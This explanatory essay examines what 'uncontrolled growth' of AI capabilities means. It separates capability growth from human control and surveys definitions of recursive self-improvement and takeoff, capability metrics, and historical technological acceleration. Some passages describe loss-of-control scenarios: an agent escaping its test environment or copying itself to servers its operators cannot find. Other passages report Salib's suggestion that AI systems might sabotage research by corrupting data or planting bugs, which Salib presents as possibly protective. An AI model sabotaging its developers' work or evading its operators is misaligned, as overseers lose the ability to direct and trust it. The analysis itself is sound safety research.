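# "Uncontrolled growth" of AI capabilities: what it means and how it differs from ordinary technological acceleration

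## The two questions inside "uncontrolled growth"

"Uncontrolled growth" of AI capabilities informally describes AI systems improving at an ever faster pace while people lose the ability to direct the process. The phrase has no agreed technical meaning. Researchers use narrower terms, such as recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build better AI, which in turn helps more), intelligence explosion and loss of control. Popular accounts use these terms interchangeably. *When AI starts writing itself*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, cites a White House security memorandum, the EU AI Act and statements by the leading AI companies, all of which identify AI that builds better AI as a key concern.

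"Uncontrolled growth" combines two separate questions. The first, about growth, is whether AI progress sustains itself, so that it would keep speeding up even if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power. The second, about control, is whether people can still direct the process, slow it down or stop it.

Writers often answer both questions at once. In *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) describes "very rapid and perhaps uncontrollable technological growth" and in the next sentence calls it a point of no return for human control. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) sets out the standard story before questioning it. In that story, an AI improves itself, the improved version does the same, and this repeats until the resulting systems are superintelligent and beyond anyone's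 control. But for growth to end in loss of control, people's means of checking and correcting AI must also fall behind. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, supplied this further premise in its 2023 safety framework, which said a burst of capability gains could "outstrip our ability to anticipate and react" (quoted in Transformer). The premise may well be true, but evidence of fast growth does not establish it, because it is as much a claim about institutions and oversight as about AI.

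### Four combinations of growth and control

Computer chips are the standard example of growth that was both fast and steered. Intel cofounder Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals and predicted that this would continue. The pattern lasted more than fifty years, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* There was some feedback, because engineers used computers to design the next generation of chips. But the doubling also depended on new factories, more staff and rising investment, and the firms that paid for these could have stopped.

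The chain reaction in a nuclear reactor can amplify itself and still be controlled. Each uranium nucleus that splits releases neutrons, which split further nuclei. If each split leads on average to slightly more than one other, power rises exponentially without outside input. Operators hold the average at one by moving rods that absorb neutrons, and let it rise slightly above one when they want more power. They can do this because a small share of the neutrons, under one per cent, emerges seconds after the split, which slows the rise in power to a pace that people and machinery can follow. A feedback loop's generation time, the time one round takes, therefore affects how easily it can be controlled as well as how fast it grows.

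Change can also be slow and steady without anyone controlling it. Between roughly 1400 and 1700, the long vowels of English shifted a little in each generation. No authority planned this, and none could have undone it. The shift did no harm, so uncontrolled change is not always dangerous. A similar process with AI could be more worrying. Organisations might hand one task after another to AI systems at an even pace, with each step looking reversible, and after twenty years nobody would be left who could do the work without them.

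The feared case is growth that both amplifies itself and escapes human direction. In a forest fire in high wind, for example, burning trees dry and ignite their neighbours, and crews can do little until the wind drops or the fuel runs out. In the AI version, systems do the research that produces their successors, each successor arrives sooner than the last, and people can neither correct nor halt the process. Like the fire, a process can be out of control and still have a limit, so even if AI progress must eventually run short of something, it doesn't follow that people will be in charge in the meantime.

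The four cases show that evidence of fast growth is not evidence of lost control, though the two are often confused. A steep capability curve is consistent with growth that people control, as in the chip industry, and with growth that they don't, as in the fire. An AI agent that breaks out of its test environment shows a failure of control, but this could happen in a year of ordinary progress.

### How companies make a frontier model, and where AI enters

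A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. To make one, a company gathers data, much of it text and computer code, and chooses a design for a neural network. It then runs a training process that adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve its outputs. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. The company then tests the model, releases it or uses it internally, and starts on the next one.

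Several inputs go into this work. Training compute is the amount of calculation used in training, which depends on chips, electricity and money. Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. For example, in a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as they can. The hardware is standardised and the task is fixed, so any time they save comes from better methods. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, they have cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, in 82 documented steps.

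Such steps come out of experiments, and most experiments fail. Two of the contest's most active contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that did not work. The routine is similar at a large company. Transformer describes it as painstaking work in which researchers adjust settings, run thousands of tests, compare the outputs and look for ways to get more from the same hardware. These experiments use computing power in addition to what the final training run needs, and researchers decide which ones to run. Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, a non-profit that studies the automation of AI research, told Transformer that the top researchers behind the biggest innovations might number only in the "double digits".

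AI now contributes to this process in several ways. Models write code for training software and experiments. They also produce training data. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, its researcher Sébastien Bubeck described a loop in which the previous model helps generate data for the next. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced the same year, searches for better algorithms, including ones for training the models it runs on. The most detailed outside look at a company's daily practice comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, which spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining research at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found human researchers still in control and AI mostly assisting them, but saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon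 play a larger role.

AI R&D automation is the general name for AI systems doing work that goes into building later AI systems. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the loop that follows. A company hands a large share of its coding and experiments to its current model, so the next model arrives sooner. That model takes on more of the work, and the one after it arrives sooner still. Each round also leaves less time to check that a new model is safe before it starts helping to build its successor. The loop doesn't require a single machine that rewrites its own code. A report from the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, described recursive improvement as happening through the automation of research and development across a whole technology, which is closer to what companies do now.

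People are still part of the loop, mainly in choosing what to work on. Reinforcement learning suits coding and mathematics because software can check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Both are true of choosing a new research direction. Human involvement slows the loop but also lets people steer it. The questions of growth and control are therefore connected here, because a company that removes people to gain speed also gives up some control. Transformer notes that the advantage of automating first is a strong incentive to do so.

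Whether the loop could sustain itself depends on inputs that AI cannot supply from inside a laboratory. Davidson calls limited computing power the strongest objection to an explosion driven by software alone, since finding better algorithms takes experiments and experiments need chips. He counters that an AI could find large efficiency gains on existing hardware. Data may be another limit, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, has argued that the need for real-world information will slow progress. Davidson doubts that this holds for AI research, because the companies that build the models also generate the most relevant data, the records of how their own staff do research.

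The number of inputs also makes any speed-up hard to explain. A company may progress faster because it bought more chips, hired more people, acquired new data or had one good idea, and none of these means that AI is speeding up its own development. METR had to consider each of them at Anthropic before it could attribute any of the speed-up there to AI.

### Controlling a system and steering its development

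In this debate, "control" can mean control of a particular AI system that is running now, or control of the course of AI development as a whole, including how fast companies build more capable systems, of what kind, and under which conditions. Mueller and Snell (2026) complain that even authors who discuss loss of control at length rarely begin by saying what control is. Mueller and Snell tie it to the "setting and getting of goals", which applies to both meanings but involves very different requirements in each case.

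Controlling a running system means that an operator can give it a task, have it carry out that task and no other, and stop it. The tools are technical and apply to the individual system, such as limits on what it can reach, monitoring, and a reliable way to shut it down. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) deals mainly with this kind of control. It argues that researchers still understand too little about how a system's abilities and tendencies contribute to the danger, so it focuses on deployment context, meaning the use operators intend for the system and the environment they place it in.

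No single person or company controls the course of AI development. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for companies to slow down together, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, while Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and President Trump did not. People steer development through law, agreements between rivals and outside inspection. In December, *AI #197*, by the blogger thezvi, covered a second essay by Amodei, with proposals for legislation, and OpenAI's decision to admit some form of embedded evaluators. It also covered an argument over whether people should ever hand the future to AI systems, even well-behaved ones. A deliberate handover would end human steering even if no AI system had disobeyed.

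Control at one level does not ensure control at the other. A company might be able to switch off every agent it runs but still feel unable to slow down because its competitors would not. Governments might agree to halt all training, and everyone might comply, but an agent already running could still copy itself to a server its operators could not find.

### How the two main yardsticks work

Two measures of AI capability dominate the discussion of growth, the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index. Neither says anything about control.

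METR builds the time horizon from tasks that both people and AI models attempt. In the original version, by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, there were 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In human working time they ranged from one second to 30 hours. Picking out a shell script in a list of four file names, for example, takes a person about three seconds, and speeding up a program for testing financial trades takes about eight hours. Skilled professionals did most of the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful attempts became the task's length. Each model then tried each task about eight times. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and the researchers fit an S-shaped curve to the decline:

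p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time the task takes a human, β sets how steeply the curve falls, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero and p is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon thus describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models usually finish much faster than people do. The human times come from people new to the code, so they are closer to a freelancer's times than to those of an employee who knows the project. One of the original authors, writing for METR (2026), adds that nobody can safely delegate every task below the horizon, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98 per cent or more.

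The method needs both tasks that a model can do and tasks that it cannot, so it can't set an upper limit on the horizon of a model that solves nearly everything (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, but it had no valid human timing for 29 per cent of them and used an expert's figure instead, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The method also assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, but they found that it barely rises between two and thirty minutes. A tenfold gain in horizon in that range is therefore a much smaller achievement than a tenfold gain further up. METR's updated measurements, published in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), use much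 longer and more open-ended tasks.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, takes results from existing tests and puts them on one scale. Any single test, or benchmark, is useful only for a while: early models all score near zero on it and later ones all score near the top. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by estimating the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together:

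score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, or how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. The method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, because other models tested on both benchmarks link them. The first fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The published index, maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses 41 benchmarks.

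The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and it requires at least four benchmark results before it scores a model. Because it fits all the data jointly, a model's score can shift when new results for other models come in. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a change in the slope of the trend indicates faster or slower progress. Nguyen and Fithian note that the time horizon is anchored to human working time and easy to interpret, whereas the ECI gives up that anchor and can therefore combine many kinds of test.

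Ho and colleagues concede that one number cannot really capture what a model can do, and they chose it for simplicity. Developers can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which inflates the index. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a more basic objection by comparing the ECI to IQ. It argues that the modelling assumptions fix the size of each interval, so a ten-point rise low on the scale need not be the same amount of improvement as a ten-point rise near the top.

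## How researchers define self-improvement, intelligence explosion and capability jumps

Researchers wrote about recursive self-improvement and intelligence explosions long before AI could contribute to AI research, and later authors have kept the terms but changed their meanings. As a result, a company can already meet one published definition of recursive self-improvement while being years away from meeting another. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* criticizes the use of "self-improving artificial intelligence" as "magic words" that explain everything.

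### Good, Yudkowsky and the capacity to improve

Most authors trace the idea of an intelligence explosion to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better ones, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. His paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need to make, but only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that later quotations often leave out.

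His argument does not show that better design would lead to an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites it as an example of treating full automation as sufficient for acceleration. Each machine might design a better successor while progress slowed, because each improvement was harder to find than the last.

In the late 1940s John von Neumann asked when machines that build other machines produce worse ones. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), he answered that an automaton below some critical size can only build simpler automata, while a larger one can build automata more complex than itself, and the process can become "explosive". Von Neumann never defined what he meant by complexity, but many later writers kept the idea of a threshold and assumed that self-improvement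 would begin abruptly once an AI crossed one.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised, and perhaps coined, the term "recursive self-improvement" in texts from 2001 and 2008. He meant something narrower than AI that improves AI. As Zhang and colleagues put it, the improvement must expand the system's capacity to improve, not just its performance at its tasks. For example, if an AI finds a way to train its successor at half the cost, that improvement is recursive in Yudkowsky's sense only if the successor is also better at finding such savings.

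LessWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an entry on the forum that Yudkowsky founded, describes his expectation that an agent that merely improves itself gets a linear series of gains, while one that improves its ability to improve gets exponentially more from each step. The exponential gain is an assumption, because the remaining problems can get harder faster than the system gets better at research. *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement* summarises his argument, from a 2008 post, that a process that is good at developing other processes should either flatline or "FOOM", his word for a sudden explosion, when turned on itself. He thought anything in between was very unlikely.

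The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy later expanded the distinction into three levels, which Zhang and colleagues use to classify current systems. At the lowest level, a program changes its own code without getting better, as some computer viruses do to avoid detection. In weak self-improvement, a system gets better using a fixed method, with diminishing returns. In strong self-improvement, the system also improves the method it uses to get better. Zhang and colleagues place virtually all of today's language models and agents at the weak level and find that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong level.

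### Takeoff: how fast, and measured where?

"Takeoff" is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described its speed with a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, whether it comes from people or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement takes. If a company's AI doubles the effort that goes into research, but each gain takes three times as much effort as before, progress slows. Bostrom used the term crossover for the point after which the system's own work drives most of its improvement. He called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days.

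The Daily Omnivore's blog entry *Recursive Self-improvement* (2015) defines a "hard" takeoff as one in which a single project rapidly improves itself over a few years or even days, and a "soft" takeoff as a longer process in which society absorbs gradual improvements. A two-year takeoff would be hard by this definition and moderate by Bostrom's. The entry also reports an objection from the technologist Ramez Naam, who regarded corporations as superintelligences that already improve themselves. He gave the example of Intel, where feedback in chip design had not led to a hard takeoff. This example is weaker evidence about a loop without people in it, because Intel's chip designs improved only as fast as its engineers could work.

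In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined the speed of a takeoff by economic output rather than by laboratory measures of AI. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. At 3 per cent annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be much faster than past growth. Statisticians could check his criterion from published figures, unlike Bostrom's, but only after AI had spread through the economy.

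Progress in the laboratory might not show up in economic output at all. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. Models could quickly get better at speeding up training code, where tests give immediate results, and improve much more slowly at the work that most businesses pay for. AI research would then accelerate without a takeoff in Christiano's sense.

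### The definitions of 2026

By 2026 AI was doing real work in AI laboratories, and authors had to decide how much of the work it must do to count as self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues report that Favaro and Clark (2026), writing for Anthropic, define recursive self-improvement as a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. This definition requires AI to do all the work, but it doesn't require progress to speed up. Lermen (2026) quotes a forecast by Jack Clark, who is also a co-founder of Anthropic, giving a 60 per cent chance that AI research and development with no human involvement would exist by the end of 2028. That forecast could also come true without progress becoming any faster.

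In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) defines self-improvement broadly, as any loop in which AI contributes to building better AI. This ranges from cases where people do almost all the work to cases where AI does everything, and the AI may edit its own files or build an entirely new system. The definition covers loops that explode, loops that multiply the speed of progress by a fixed amount, and loops whose gains quickly fizzle out. Including failures lets Ord ask which loops accelerate without assuming the answer in his definition.

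Cunningham and colleagues find "recursive self-improvement" too inconsistent to use for their analysis and replace it with four terms:

- A feedback loop exists when a system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow. Arguably most technologies have one, and AI has had one for a long time.
- R&D automatability means that AI can make technological improvements on its own that at least match those of human researchers, at equal cost. A company might still employ people, because of regulation or because it adopts the technology slowly.
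- Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI is sufficient to speed up progress in AI capabilities without any growth in inputs from outside, such as human labour and training compute.
- An intelligence explosion means that capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

The last of these is what mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects one to happen literally, and he explains that researchers who use such models generally expect them to stop fitting reality before that point. He also shows that growth can outpace every exponential without reaching infinity at a fixed date, so the strict definition excludes some very fast growth.

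GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) gives a more practical definition of an intelligence explosion, as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. Alan Chan wrote the paper with many co-authors, including Clark, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They argue that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, but a company can run many copies of an AI system in parallel, so automating this work could add the equivalent of millions more. These systems would then help build better successors, which would increase the effective workforce again. Chan and his co-authors think preliminary evidence suggests that this could overcome diminishing returns and the tasks that are hard to automate, though they present it as a possibility to prepare for.

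Progress can meet this definition without self-sustaining acceleration, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose automation makes research twenty times faster in a single step, and progress then stays at the new pace. Five years of progress would fit into three months, which meets GovAI's definition of an explosion, but the pace is no longer rising. Conversely, if growth rose from 10 to 11 per cent a year over a decade with no new outside inputs, the acceleration would be self-sustaining, but few people would notice it.

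*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a report mainly by Google DeepMind researchers, describes recursive improvement as one of several routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, which it defines as a system more capable than large organisations of people. The other routes are scaling up, finding a new kind of AI, and combining many AI agents into a collective. The routes can run in parallel, and a larger pool of agents can also do more AI research. The report includes in recursive improvement both AI that speeds up research and AI that creates or selects training data for the next model, the kind of loop Bubeck described at OpenAI.

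### Three loops with different delays

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds two hardware feedback loops to the usual picture of self-improvement, which involves only software. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and the methods companies apply to a model after its main training. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of firms such as Nvidia, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC and ASML, which builds the machines that print chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the materials and build and run the factories.

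The loops differ most in how long one round takes. Training a leading model takes about three months, though smaller improvements to a finished model can arrive within days. Fitting new technology into chip factories and printing a stock of chips takes many months, and building new factories takes years. Forethought expects companies to automate the loops in the same order, because software work is entirely virtual and AI laboratories can record their own staff doing it, while much of the knowledge in chip research passes from master to apprentice outside those laboratories.

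An explosion might require only software improvements, software and chip technology together, or all three loops, which Forethought calls a full-stack explosion. Forethought puts the chance that progress would speed up after full automation at roughly 50 per cent for software, 75 per cent for software with chip technology, and 90 per cent for the full stack. It describes these estimates as very rough, and they exclude human obstacles such as regulation and war. On this account, the full-stack explosion is the most likely but would be the least sudden, because it depends on the loops that are slowest to start.

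This complicates the idea of growth "without outside inputs", because a chip is an outside input to the software loop but a product of the full-stack loop. The same AI industry could therefore fail the test for self-sustaining acceleration if the boundary is drawn around a laboratory, and pass it if the boundary also includes mines and factories. The boundary also matters for control. One company could run the software loop on chips it already owns, while the full-stack loop would depend on suppliers in many countries, any of which could delay it.

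### One company under each definition

At a hypothetical company, AI writes nine-tenths of the code, while human researchers choose the experiments and decide what to train. The company buys more chips every year. Its best model gains 15 points a year on a capability index, the same fast pace as before the AI began writing code.

| Definition | Does the company meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Good: intelligence explosion | No | No machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity |
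| Yudkowsky: recursive self-improvement | Unclear | It depends on whether each model is better at improving models than the last |
| Bostrom: takeoff | No | The AI is still below human level in research, and people direct the effort |
| Christiano: slow or fast takeoff | No | World output is not doubling within four years |
| Favaro and Clark: recursive self-improvement | No | People still make the research decisions |
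| Ord: recursive self-improvement | Yes | AI contributes to building better AI |
| Cunningham and colleagues: feedback loop | Yes | Today's model helps to make tomorrow's |
| Cunningham and colleagues: automatability | No | The AI cannot yet replace the researchers at equal cost |
| Cunningham and colleagues: self-sustaining acceleration | No | Progress is not speeding up, even with more chips |
| GovAI: intelligence explosion | No | A year of progress still takes a year |
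| Genewein and colleagues: recursive improvement | Yes, in a partial form | AI speeds up part of the research |

The company meets only the broadest definitions, so a headline that it "has achieved recursive self-improvement" could be true without giving readers any information about how fast the improvement is.

But a constant pace alone doesn't show that the AI contributes nothing. Cunningham and colleagues point out that in industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort because good ideas get harder to find. Without the AI, the company might have slowed to ten points a year.

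If the company in this case dismissed all its researchers, let the AI choose the experiments and still gained 15 points a year, it would meet Favaro and Clark's definition but remain far from an explosion. If it instead froze its chip purchases and headcount, people still chose every experiment, and the yearly gains rose anyway, that would be evidence of self-sustaining acceleration without full automation.

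### Does the loop need an AI that wants to improve?

In the classic story, an AI agent improves itself because greater capability helps it reach its goals. In a May 2024 paper, Salib argues that most AI systems capable of improving themselves would have good reason not to. He applies the standard case for AI risk to the AI itself. Like people, it can't be sure that a more capable system it builds will share its goals. When he uses words like "fear", he means only that a system acts as if it had such states.

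Salib illustrates this with an AI rewarded in training for making paper clips. It learns to value bending metal into the right shape. It trains a more capable successor on the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting clips is faster and learns to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips, but it is also a stronger rival to the original for the same metal. Using the same reward did not pass on the original's goal, because goals form during training and nobody can yet read them from the finished network. Experimenters have seen a simple version of this. They rewarded an agent for opening chests in a setting where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

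Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back from building a better one depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving AI, recognising the risk from a better AI, and aligning a better AI with its own goals. He expects recognition to come first and alignment last, because most people can understand the risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and none has solved alignment. An AI that gained the abilities in this order would hold off on improving AI until it could align its successor, so Salib predicts a plateau at about human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

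Much of Salib's argument depends on that condition, which need not hold in a loop run by a company. An engineer asks a model to make training code run faster, a test measures the result, and managers decide whether to train the successor. The model must be able to do the task, but it doesn't need to want a successor or even represent one. Salib concedes most of this. He writes that people could push AI to superhuman levels themselves, including by letting millions of human-level copies work together. They could also use narrow systems with no awareness of their own goals to improve AI, which he considers a serious danger but excludes from his definition of self-improvement. His argument thus makes it less plausible that a lone agent would rewrite itself, but it largely doesn't apply to a loop run by a company.

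Salib suggests that AI systems might corrupt researchers' data or plant bugs in their code to keep better models from being built. He sees this as a possible protection for humanity, but a company whose systems did this would have lost control of its research even as its progress slowed.

### Jumps, and the dispute over emergence

A capability jump is a gain in one step that is much larger than the earlier trend predicted. To measure one, a researcher fits a trend to earlier models, extends it to the date of the new model and compares the prediction with the result. Suppose the best score on an index has risen by 15 points a year, and a new model arrives two months after the previous record. The trend predicts a gain of 2.5 points. If the model gains 10, it exceeds the prediction by 7.5 points, or half a year of progress at the old rate. If the gap had been eight months, the trend would have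 predicted all 10 points, and the gain would not count as a jump.

Forethought, by contrast, defines a "GPT-sized" jump by the size of the gain, however long it takes. One jump is as large as the gain from GPT-2 to GPT-3 or from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Forethought estimates that software improvements could deliver about four such jumps before reaching physical limits, if computing power and efficiency keep translating into capability as they have recently. Those four jumps might be an ordinary trend if they took ten years but an intelligence explosion if they took one.

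Jumps and explosions can therefore occur separately. One good idea can cause a jump, after which the old trend resumes, while an explosion can consist of many small, quick steps, none of which stands out from the ones just before it. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a temporary "growth spurt", in which AI accelerates one part of the work until another part limits overall progress. For example, if a piece of low-level software already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double its efficiency, and the spurt then ends.

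Whether progress appears as a jump can depend on the scale used to measure it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress has been roughly linear in Elo, the standard rating system. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, and on that measure the same progress is exponential. He also compares two measures of a system's reliability, its accuracy and its average time between mistakes. As accuracy approaches 100 per cent, the average time between mistakes grows without limit, so a graph of it shows an explosion while a graph of accuracy levels off.

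Researchers argued over the same problem when language models seemed to gain abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, models scored close to zero over a wide range of sizes and then improved sharply at larger sizes.

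Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring method often produced the apparent jumps. Many tests gave credit only for completely correct answers. If a model gets each of an answer's ten parts right with independent probability p, its chance of getting the whole answer right is p¹⁰. Raising p from 60 to 80 to 95 per cent lifts the test score from under 1 per cent to about 11 and then 60, so steady improvement in the underlying skill looks like a sudden jump. When the researchers gave partial credit on arithmetic tasks, much of the suddenness disappeared.

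Later work supports part of each position. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text in training instead of by size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their text prediction passed a threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit. So the choice of metric explains many of the sudden gains, but probably not all. An all-or-nothing score can also be the right one in practice, since a program with one wrong line may not run.

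The dispute is about how ability changes with a model's size or the quality of its training, and has little to do with how fast capabilities improve over time. If companies build steadily larger models, an ability may appear abruptly in one of them while overall capabilities stay on the same trend. Such a jump would still matter for safety, because a company could train a model without knowing beforehand that it would gain a new ability.

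## What ordinary technological acceleration looks like in the historical record

Judging whether AI progress is unusual requires comparing it with earlier technologies. The historical record includes exponential growth that lasted for decades, single inventions that arrived centuries ahead of trend, and a world population that grew faster than exponentially for most of its history. Some of the fastest growth depended on people adding money and staff every year, and at least one case came from a feedback loop that nobody directed.

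### Moore's law and its rising cost

Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, has required a growing research effort, although on a graph the progress looks self-sustaining. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that by the 2010s the same doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Their measure of research productivity rests on an equation that Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* sets out before criticising how economists use it:

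productivity growth = research productivity × number of researchers

They calculate research productivity by dividing the yearly growth rate of whatever the researchers are improving by the number of researchers. For chips they use the growth in component density, and for farming the growth in yields. They estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, so that money spent on laboratory equipment counts too.

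Chip density kept growing at about the same rate while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell to about an eighteenth of its earlier level. At that level, a research effort the size of the one in the early 1970s would take about 36 years to double chip density, instead of two. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity for chips falls by about 7 per cent a year, halving every ten years or so. For crop seeds, it falls by about 5 per cent a year, halving roughly every 14 years. Graphs of chip density or crop yields don't show this decline because they leave out the research inputs.

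Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, accept that research effort in farming grew much faster than productivity but deny that researchers became less productive. They object to dividing this year's growth by this year's researchers, because research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises productivity over many years and also loses value. The loss of value matters more than the delay. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, a fixed delay changes the calculated level of research productivity but not how fast it falls. But when a pest adapts to a resistant variety of wheat, breeders must do new research just to keep the yield where it was, and dividing growth by the number of researchers treats that work as producing nothing.

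Other economists measure ideas by counting patents. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026), a study of patenting by all US firms over 45 years found that patents per unit of research input were rising. The study also found a fairly steady link between a firm's growth in patents and its labour productivity, which suggests that firms were not simply patenting smaller inventions.

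Economists still disagree about whether ideas are getting harder to find. They agree much more widely that steady progress came with a large and continuing increase in research effort, which is the fact that prompted the debate.

### How often progress jumps

Progress that looks steady over a century can still include sudden steps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measured each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. If five years brought as much progress as the old rate would have brought in a hundred, the jump was 95 years. The investigation classed a jump as substantial if it was more than ten years and large if it was at least a hundred. It classed a jump as robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside it.

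The researchers examined 38 trends, from bridge spans to the speed of messages across the Atlantic, and found 88 substantial jumps. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 of those were also robust. Ten events produced those 14 jumps, since one invention can affect several measures at once. The researchers chose trends that they expected to contain jumps, so they treat their counts as a rough upper bound on how common jumps are. Even in these trends, large robust jumps accounted for only 14 per cent of total progress on average.

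| Kind of measure | Example | Trends examined | Trends with a large jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product | Size of the largest ships | 16 | 11 |
| Basic physical feature | Light intensity | 8 | 3 |
| Performance of a product at its main purpose | Cotton ginned per person per day | 6 | 0 |
| Other | Total production of books | 8 | 1 |

Jumps were most common in features such as size and height, which a determined builder can push to an extreme by sacrificing everything else. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the Great Eastern, a nineteenth-century steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It ran at a loss for years and apparently never filled its holds. The Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells about 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was only accurate enough to hit a city. A score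 on a single AI benchmark can jump in the same way if a company tunes a model for that benchmark and nothing else improves.

In other cases, technology improved steadily but the chosen measure did not show it. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but this did not affect the transatlantic speed record until they could cross the ocean. The record then jumped in 1919, when Alcock and Brown made the first non-stop crossing at about four times the speed of the fastest liners. Grace thinks the same happened with intercontinental missiles, and that anyone comparing the trends for rockets and planes could plausibly have predicted that jump. Tests that give an AI no credit unless every part of its answer is right can hide progress in the same way.

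Nuclear weapons are harder to explain this way. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which AI Impacts counts as a jump of about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace suggests several possible causes, including newly discovered physics, a sharp rise in spending and a chain reaction that works only above a certain mass of material. Technologies can therefore depart completely from past trends, but this jump came with an enormous increase in outside inputs, since the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 prices.

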